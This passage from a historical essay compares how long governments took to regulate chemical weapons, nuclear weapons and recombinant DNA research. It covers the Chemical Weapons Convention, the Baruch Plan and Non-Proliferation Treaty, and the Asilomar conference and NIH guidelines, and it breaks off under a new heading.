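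In September 1989 Bush, by now president, offered to destroy more than 80 per cent of the American stockpile if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same level, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms* reported. He and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement on 1 June 1990 to stop production and begin destroying their stocks. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the later treaty, the two governments missed their own deadline for agreeing inspection procedures, and the accord had not entered into force when the paper was written. But it publicly committed the two largest holders to giving up most of their stocks, which made it easier to ask other countries to do the same.

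Military secrecy caused the last serious dispute. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes how diplomats first imagined a challenge inspection as a dramatic last resort. They still had to settle how much an inspector could see at a base that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. They completed the text in August 1992, and 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993. The convention would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came from Hungary in October 1996. The United States ratified four days before the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

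### What the convention requires

The convention bans developing, making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons in all circumstances, including retaliation. Members had to destroy existing stocks within ten years, although the treaty allowed extensions. They also agreed not to use tear gas as a method of warfare, which settled most of the argument that had delayed American ratification of the Protocol.

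The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon addresses the problem that had defeated the 1925 export ban. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. This test, called the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written. Zanders traces it to League of Nations committees that took up the questions left over from 1925.

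The convention checks compliance in three main ways. Each member first declares its weapons, its production plants and its relevant chemical factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty created. Inspectors then visit declared sites, with the amount of scrutiny depending on three lists of chemicals called schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research and protection.
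- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, including important ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. One is phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because too many industries need it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal under the convention's general purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon.

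The third check is the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other government may not refuse. That government can cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see inside, and the OPCW's executive council can vote by a three-quarters majority to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive. Governments spent years arguing over this power, yet no member used it in the convention's first 25 years.

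### Which explanation fits the delay?

Historians and officials usually attribute the delay to the military usefulness of chemical weapons, the difficulty of verifying a ban, or Cold War distrust. Dividing the 82 years into periods helps test these explanations.

| Period | Years | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Ypres to the signing of the Protocol | 10.2 | One failed treaty, then a ban on use |
| Protocol to the Geneva agenda of August 1968 | 43.2 | A failed disarmament conference (1932–37), then general disarmament plans |
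| Agenda to Soviet acceptance of challenge inspections | 19.0 | Talks stall over inspection |
| Soviet acceptance to the signing of the convention | 5.4 | Negotiators settle the details |
| Signing to entry into force | 4.3 | States ratify |

Cold War distrust is consistent with the 19 years of stalled talks and the sudden progress after 1987, but it cannot explain why governments also failed to agree on disarmament in the 1920s and 1930s. More than half of the delay came before chemical weapons became a separate item on the Geneva agenda, and the Cold War covers only about half of that period.

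The difficulty of verification explains only part of the delay. Chemical plants also have civilian uses, and working out how to inspect them took time. But negotiators had a basic design for inspections by the 1970s, and in 1983 the United States invited other delegations to Utah to see how inspectors could verify the destruction of a stockpile. The Soviet Union declined to come. For much of the delay, the obstacle was getting permission to inspect. Governments would also sign a ban without inspections when they did not expect to need the weapon, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

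That points to military usefulness, which Trager also uses to explain why only the chemical treaty has monitoring. Usefulness fits the American position of 1969 well, but it does not by itself explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987, when NATO still counted Soviet chemical weapons as an advantage for Moscow. The most convincing account is that governments valued chemical weapons enough to insist on inspecting their rivals, but distrusted those rivals too much to accept inspections themselves. Once the Soviet government decided to admit inspectors, the remaining work took less than ten years.

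### Compliance in 2026

The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. In July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, the United States became the last country to finish destroying its declared stockpile.

Undeclared weapons are a harder problem. Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. It hid part of its programme, and the OPCW later found that government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit sites that had been closed to them. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026 and verified the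 destruction of 42 unfilled bombs in August. Nineteen of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration were still open. Russia disputes the findings against the Assad government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

Britain calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. In November 2026 the British delegation accused Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents in 2018 and 2020 and of using tear gas and similar agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia has denied such accusations. Britain wants the OPCW to identify who used the chemicals in Ukraine and has asked Sudan to investigate reports of chemical attacks there. Old weapons also remain. China says that Japan has missed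 four deadlines for destroying the munitions its army abandoned in China and may miss a fifth in 2027, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

The convention has removed the large declared arsenals, which the Protocol did not require. It has been much less successful at stopping a government willing to lie to inspectors, particularly one with a powerful ally.

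### The dates on the common clocks

| Clock | Event | Years from Ypres |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Hague Declaration signed, 29 July 1899 | −15.7 |
| First restraint | No separate non-binding stage before the first rule | – |
| First binding rule | Hague Declaration in force, 4 September 1900 | −14.6 |
| First demonstration | Ypres, 22 April 1915 | 0 |
| Ban on use, signed | Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925 | 10.2 |
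| Ban on use, in force | Geneva Protocol, 8 February 1928 | 12.8 |
| Full regime | Chemical Weapons Convention in force, 29 April 1997 | 82.0 |

Strictly, the governance lag for chemical weapons is negative, because the Hague Declaration came before Ypres. The 12.8 years from Ypres to the Protocol's entry into force are more useful for comparison with other technologies, since they measure how long governments took to bring a general ban into force after seeing what gas could do. The United States, however, did not join the Protocol until 60.0 years after Ypres. Counting to the start of the full regime also slightly understates the lag, because Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, became a member only in December 1997. Counting to that date would make the lag 82.6 years.

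## Why did nuclear weapons have no non-proliferation treaty until 1970?

The United States had a binding law on atomic energy about a year after the first nuclear explosion, but a general treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took 24.6 years. Both lags start on 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. The army kept Trinity secret, so the first public demonstration was the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, but starting there would shorten each lag by only three weeks.

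### A national law in one year

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It made the federal government the owner of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of producing them. Information about atomic weapons became secret unless the agency decided otherwise, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

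Congress could act quickly because the government already owned the wartime bomb programme (the Manhattan Project) and there was no private nuclear industry to resist. Politicians mostly argued about whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made an international agreement harder to reach. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the act ended the collaboration, and in January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, argues in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the act pushed other countries towards independent programmes too.

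### The plan for international ownership

Those talks took place in a commission that the UN General Assembly created in January 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had chaired a public power agency, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee's main scientific adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos bomb laboratory.

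The Acheson–Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, started from a technical problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a government that owned one could change its mind whatever it had promised the inspectors. The committee therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments altogether and give it to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would:

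- own and run uranium mines and refineries
- own the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium
- do all research on nuclear explosives
- supply fuel to national power stations, and license and inspect them

The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The committee also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, but this turned out to be impossible.

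Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, but on 14 June 1946 Baruch presented his own version to the UN commission. It left mining and refining to private industry and was much tougher on violators. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it in the Security Council.

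The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the UN, and in the commission it could count only on Poland's support. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council voted for it. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto in such cases was essential, so he could not easily give way.

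A more serious dispute was over the order of disarmament. The United States would give up its know-how first, then its plants, and finally its bombs, and the plan set no date for it to stop making more. A survey of the world's uranium would come near the start, so foreign teams would enter the Soviet Union long before the Americans surrendered a weapon. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet government had only two useful secrets, its uranium reserves and the progress of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both immediately.

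Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and punish violations under national laws. The United States had only about half a dozen bombs, but it relied on them to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe and would not give them up without inspections.

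Soviet leaders had strong reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. They saw the secrecy of their factories' locations as protection against an American atomic attack, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in general. He had also ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, which Baruch's plan would have stopped while the Americans still knew how to build a bomb. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked any further progress, and in May 1948 the commission reported an impasse.

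### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they did not fear an arms race enough to make concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role. They concede that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side.

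Documents from Stalin's files mostly support them. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with inspectors, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, cautions that this does not show he wanted an agreement or thought one possible. He also wanted to deny the Americans any political advantage from the bomb, and he needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to do that. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

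Others think the United States missed a chance. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind about the bomb after Hiroshima and joined Acheson in urging international control. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) writes that if Truman had followed their approach, the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" to check the spread of nuclear weapons.

In June 1947 Gromyko offered a new plan under which governments would keep their own mines and reactors, and international inspectors would visit them periodically and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote home that the odds of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But he helped write the Western majority's statement rejecting the plan in April 1948, and later regretted the rejection. The statement called it "completely unrealistic" to expect a country to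 renounce atomic weapons without any assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. By 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had accepted roughly the terms it had called unrealistic.

Goldschmidt thought that serious talks might have led to an early non-proliferation treaty, with two nuclear powers and small arsenals, though he did not believe that either superpower would have disarmed in 1948. Gromyko's remark about Stalin does not refute this, because such a treaty would have let Stalin keep his bomb. But Britain had already decided to build a bomb and would have had to stop, and the Soviet plan still required a ban on atomic weapons to take effect before inspections began. Zaidi and Dafoe have the better case on abolishing the bomb. Goldschmidt's more modest treaty was unlikely to succeed, but nobody tried it.

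Some governments did accept a binding ban in these years because they had lost the war. The peace treaties that Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania signed in February 1947 forbade them to possess, make or test atomic weapons.

### Reactors spread before the rules did

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested atomic bombs, and international ownership was no longer a serious prospect. In a speech to the UN that December, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme to share nuclear materials and knowledge for civilian use through a new agency. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), came into being in July 1957.

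The IAEA promotes nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Countries own their reactors and the agency inspects them, an arrangement much closer to the Soviet proposal of 1947 than to the Baruch Plan. Early inspections applied only where a supplier or the country itself had agreed to them, and the agency's first inspection system, in 1961, covered only small reactors.

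Before the treaty, the United States and other suppliers exported reactors and trained foreign scientists. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, accepts that Atoms for Peace probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, but credits it with creating many of the institutions that later limited that spread.

In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed a simpler agreement, in which countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand them over and all other countries would promise not to acquire them. The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution along these lines in December 1961. The resolution was not binding, but it avoided the argument that had ruined the 1946 talks, because it let the nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being.

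### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

The first treaty to limit the nuclear powers' own testing worldwide came from separate talks. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Governments and scientists began to call for an end to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in 1958 and voluntarily stopped testing that November. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the talks' difficulties to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume tests and competition for public opinion. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

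In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. The crisis frightened both leaders and gave them a reason to show that they could cooperate, but their governments still disagreed about how to detect nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government offered three.

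In the summer of 1963 both sides gave up on banning underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, entered into force on 10 October, 18.2 years after Trinity. The ten days are a little misleading, because the United States and Britain had proposed a similar treaty in August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis probably helped change the Soviet position, and the growing split with China may also have made a deal with the United States more attractive.

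The treaty reduced fallout but did little to stop the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. France, which had first tested a bomb in 1960, refused to sign, and so did China, which tested its first in October 1964.

The missile crisis also alarmed Latin American governments, which did not want either superpower to station weapons in their region. In February 1967 they signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and took effect for its first members in April 1968. Cuba was the last of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries to sign, in 1995.

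### West Germany and the bargain of 1968

After the Irish resolution, the main obstacle to a worldwide treaty was West Germany. It had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the United States was planning the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries, including West Germany. Washington hoped the fleet would satisfy the Germans without giving them a bomb of their own. The Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in 1941, objected to anything that brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons.

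The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over sharing nuclear weapons with allies between 1964 and 1966, according to CNA. The United States gave up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, and the treaty would forbid handing nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any other country or group of countries. The Americans could still keep weapons under their own guard in West Germany and consult their allies about how to use them. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank. West Germany and its neighbours already had a joint inspection system and feared that outside inspectors would steal commercial secrets. The negotiators completed the article in January 1968.

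Countries without nuclear weapons had little reason to sign a treaty that only restricted them, so they bargained for something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, gives its members these rights and duties:

- The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, but must not help anyone else to get one.
- All other members must not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material.
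- Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those that can should help the others.
- Every member must negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline.

The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975.

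### What set the length

Superpower rivalry accounts well for the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, but it did not stop the same rivals from writing the NPT together during the Vietnam War. One way to reconcile these facts is an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other, because both then gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. This helps explain why they agreed in 1968 but not in 1946. It explains less well why there was still no treaty in the years after about 1960, when both countries were already vulnerable.

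New nuclear powers gave the superpowers a reason to hurry. Soon after China's nuclear test, President Johnson asked a committee for advice on proliferation, and in January 1965 it urged him to seek a treaty. The British and French tests had produced no comparable effort, so the number of nuclear powers cannot have been decisive by itself. China worried Washington partly because it was hostile and partly because its success suggested that many other poor countries could also build a bomb.

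The spread of reactors affected the treaty's terms more than its date. In 1946 hardly any country had a reactor, so a promise of help with nuclear power would have been worth little, and there were no IAEA inspectors yet. By the mid-1960s many governments wanted reactors, and suppliers could demand inspections in exchange. If the spread of reactors alone had determined the date, negotiations should have moved fastest in the early 1960s, but disagreement over West Germany's access to nuclear weapons held them up in those years.

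About two-thirds of the 24.6-year lag passed before the UN adopted even the non-binding Irish resolution. For much of that time the great powers were arguing about general disarmament and were not considering a treaty that only froze the list of nuclear powers. Negotiators spent most of the next five years on West Germany's status. They then needed about 18 months to finish the text, and ratification took another 20 months. Rivalry therefore caused much of the delay, but governments also had to accept a smaller goal than abolition before they could agree on a treaty.

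### The forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy traces the warning to a secret study in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973.

| Countries on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
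| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Secretly built one in 1967 |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | Never built one |

Two of the eight had the bomb by 1973, and two more built it later. So did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list. In all, ten countries have built nuclear weapons and nine still have them, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

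Forecasters assumed that countries able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet resisted the temptation. His claim fairly summarized the first three cases but did not hold up well over the next thirty. Kennedy was also warning of what might happen, partly to build support for preventing it, so the small number of nuclear powers does not prove that his fear was unreasonable.

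The NPT was only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because several countries with weapons programmes had not joined and inspectors saw only what governments declared. India's test in 1974 prompted suppliers to agree on stricter export rules, and the treaty's membership rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. The superpowers also pressed their allies to give up nuclear ambitions in return for protection. These influences are hard to separate because some countries, such as West Germany, had both an American guarantee and a treaty obligation.

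### The regime in 2026

The NPT now has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995, but they failed to agree on a final document at the last three review conferences, most recently in May 2026. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest deadlock to Iran.

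Disarmament has gone backwards in some respects. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reported that negotiators at the review conference dropped a call for the two countries to start talks on a successor. The nine nuclear powers had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian.

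### The dates on the common clocks

The first warning is hard to date because the people who knew most could not speak publicly. A few physicists tried to keep fission research secret in 1939 and 1940, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr privately warned President Roosevelt of an arms race in July 1944. The table dates the first warning from the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the bomb project, which warned that a surprise attack might destroy a country's main cities overnight.

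| Clock | Event | Years from Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Trinity, 16 July 1945 | 0 |
| First warning | Smyth Report, 12 August 1945 | 0.1 |
| First binding rule | US Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 1.0 |
| First treaties renouncing the bomb | Peace treaties with five defeated countries in force, 15 September 1947 | 2.2 |
| First restraint | Voluntary pause in testing, November 1958 | 13.3 |
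| Test ban | Partial Test Ban Treaty in force, 10 October 1963 | 18.2 |
| NPT signed | 1 July 1968 | 23.0 |
| Full regime against the spread of weapons | NPT in force, 5 March 1970 | 24.6 |
| Full regime for existing arsenals | None | Over 81, still open |

The NPT counts as a full regime only for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Its inspections do not verify disarmament by the countries it allows to keep them. A separate treaty has banned nuclear weapons outright since January 2021, but no country that has them has joined. Nuclear weapons therefore still have no close equivalent to the chemical weapons ban, after almost as many years as that ban took.

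## How did recombinant DNA research get rules in under four years?

On 23 June 1976 Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, issued guidelines for research with recombinant DNA. The first paper describing a recombinant DNA molecule had appeared 3.7 years earlier, and biologists were already arguing about safety before then, over a proposed experiment that nobody carried out.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, one of his graduate students, proposed to put recombinant molecules containing the virus's DNA into bacteria, according to a history by Yi (2025). She planned to use *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June 1971 her instructor there, Robert Pollack, telephoned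 Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists for their views and postponed that part of the work in the autumn, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

Berg's group still did the chemistry. In October 1972 David Jackson, Robert Symons and Berg reported joining SV40 DNA to DNA carrying bacterial genes, but they did not put the result into a living cell. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, took that step with two colleagues and published the work in November 1973. Cohen describes in *The Manipulation of Genes* how they spliced together segments of two plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) and inserted the product into *E. coli*. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic.

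Boyer had already told colleagues about it that June, at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire. The next morning a majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government. The two chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem. *Science* printed a version of their letter on 21 September.

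### What Berg's committee asked scientists to defer

The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee. He met a handful of colleagues on 17 April 1974, and on 18 July the committee released a letter with 11 signatures. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

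- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry, or building plasmids with combinations of resistance unknown in nature
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid

They also urged scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted they had little data and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. Several of them, including Berg, Cohen and Boyer, were asking for limits on their own field.

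Nobody could enforce the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed it. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, says the same but adds the qualification "as far as it is possible to know".

### How Asilomar matched containment to risk

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed about how dangerous the work was. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without broad categories of restriction. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted work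 with animal viruses to wait for safer methods. Settling much of this required experiments, including some of the ones in dispute.

The participants got round the problem by agreeing that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg and four colleagues published that June, has four levels:

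| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
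| High | Some experiments that could make a microbe much more harmful | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria tested for their inability to spread |

The weakened bacteria were a second safeguard, which the scientists called biological containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, was its most forceful advocate. An airlock works only if people use it properly, but a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory should do little harm even if someone carries it out.

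Some experiments still had to wait, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be held liable in court and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the meeting approved it the next day with four or five votes against. Cohen, one of the opponents, protested that he could not support a text before seeing its wording.

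### From advice to a condition of funding

The first binding rule is better dated to June 1976, when the NIH announced its guidelines, than to February 1975. According to Fredrickson, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the conference. But the committee could only advise the NIH, and the published statement urged scientists to use it "as a guide". NIH (1976), announcing the new guidelines, still described the Asilomar text as recommendations.

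Officials and scientists spent the intervening 16 months on several drafts. Most of the people who wrote in about one draft thought it too lax, and the final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement. They banned some experiments for the time being and gave each permitted type a physical level and a biological level:

- P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding aerosols. P3 required lower air pressure inside the laboratory. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and showers, as for the most dangerous known microbes.
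- EK1 meant the standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 meant a weakened strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 strain whose safety scientists had checked by feeding it to animals.

A laboratory could trade one kind of containment for the other. Someone copying random fragments of monkey DNA, for example, could work in a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or in a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

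The guidelines took effect on the day of their release. They bound only the NIH's own laboratories and, as a condition of funding, those of its grantees and contractors. A federal committee soon persuaded the other American agencies to impose the same terms on the researchers they funded. Companies were not bound, but most chose to comply, as Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

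The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, claims instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Johnson's account is more convincing because she was writing at the time, and her chronology shows that in December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration had only announced that it meant to propose regulations.

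### Legislatures took longer

Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. The strictest would have stopped the research pending a risk assessment, and others would have licensed laboratories. One bill in each chamber got through committee in 1977–78, but neither reached a floor vote. A more modest bill in 1980, which would have required companies and other unregulated laboratories to report their work to the government, also failed.

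The National Library of Medicine blames divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments. Scientists also had interests to protect. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* has a chapter called "Derailing Legislation", with a section that treats biomedical research as an "affected industry". Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and mildest bill, mainly to override local rules, but he much preferred guidelines because the NIH could revise them easily.

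Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made its own rules without waiting for Congress. Its mayor held a public hearing on the evening the NIH released its guidelines. The city then appointed a review board of residents, which met twice a week through the autumn while the council threatened a complete ban. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the residents wanted a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. In February 1977, the council passed an ordinance that applied to everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, including companies. Some other local and state governments also adopted their own rules.

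Britain already had a suitable law, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which let ministers regulate dangerous workplaces without a new act of Parliament. Regulations under it took effect in August 1978 and required anyone planning genetic manipulation, with public or private money, to notify the safety authorities and an expert advisory group. The European Community, now the European Union, adopted two directives in April 1990, one on work in contained facilities and one on releasing modified organisms into the environment. Member states had until October 1991 to pass laws implementing them.

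The lag to the first general law is therefore 5.8 years for Britain and about 19 years for the European Community. The United States had the quickest rule of the three, but its lag by this measure has not ended, because Congress has never passed a law specifically on recombinant DNA research.

### What made the quick rule possible?

Much of the speed came from having one dominant funder. The NIH paid for most of the research and could add a condition to its grants without asking Congress. Officials needed new powers to extend the rules to companies, and the federal effort to get them failed. The NIH also had to be willing to write rules. Leading scientists had asked for them, and the NIH set up its advisory committee less than three months later.

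The small number of laboratories mattered more for the voluntary pause than for the guidelines. Most of the leading researchers knew one another and could fit into one conference hall, so anyone who ignored the pause risked their colleagues' disapproval. Once the NIH could withdraw funding, it did not need these personal ties to enforce the guidelines, which it sent to about 25,000 grantees and contractors.

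Scientists at Asilomar plainly wanted to avoid legislation. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, feared that the recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation", and the lawyers spoke the night before the vote. That motive does not explain Pollack's earlier telephone call or the Gordon Conference vote, because no bill was then pending and the people involved were worried about infections. After 1976 the same wish to avoid legislation worked against further binding rules, so it probably shortened the lag to the guidelines and lengthened the lag to a statute.

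No army depended on recombinant DNA, so the NIH, unlike the negotiators of the chemical weapons ban, did not have to wait for a rival to accept inspections. This removed one obstacle to making rules, but it did not give anyone a reason to make them.

Few companies used the technique in 1976, so the guidelines met little commercial opposition, and a condition on public money covered nearly the whole field. The main bills in Congress still failed in 1977–78, even though the industry was small. Cambridge took less than eight months from its hearing to its ordinance, which shows that legislators could act quickly when the laboratories were next door and their voters were alarmed.

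### Were the first rules too strict?

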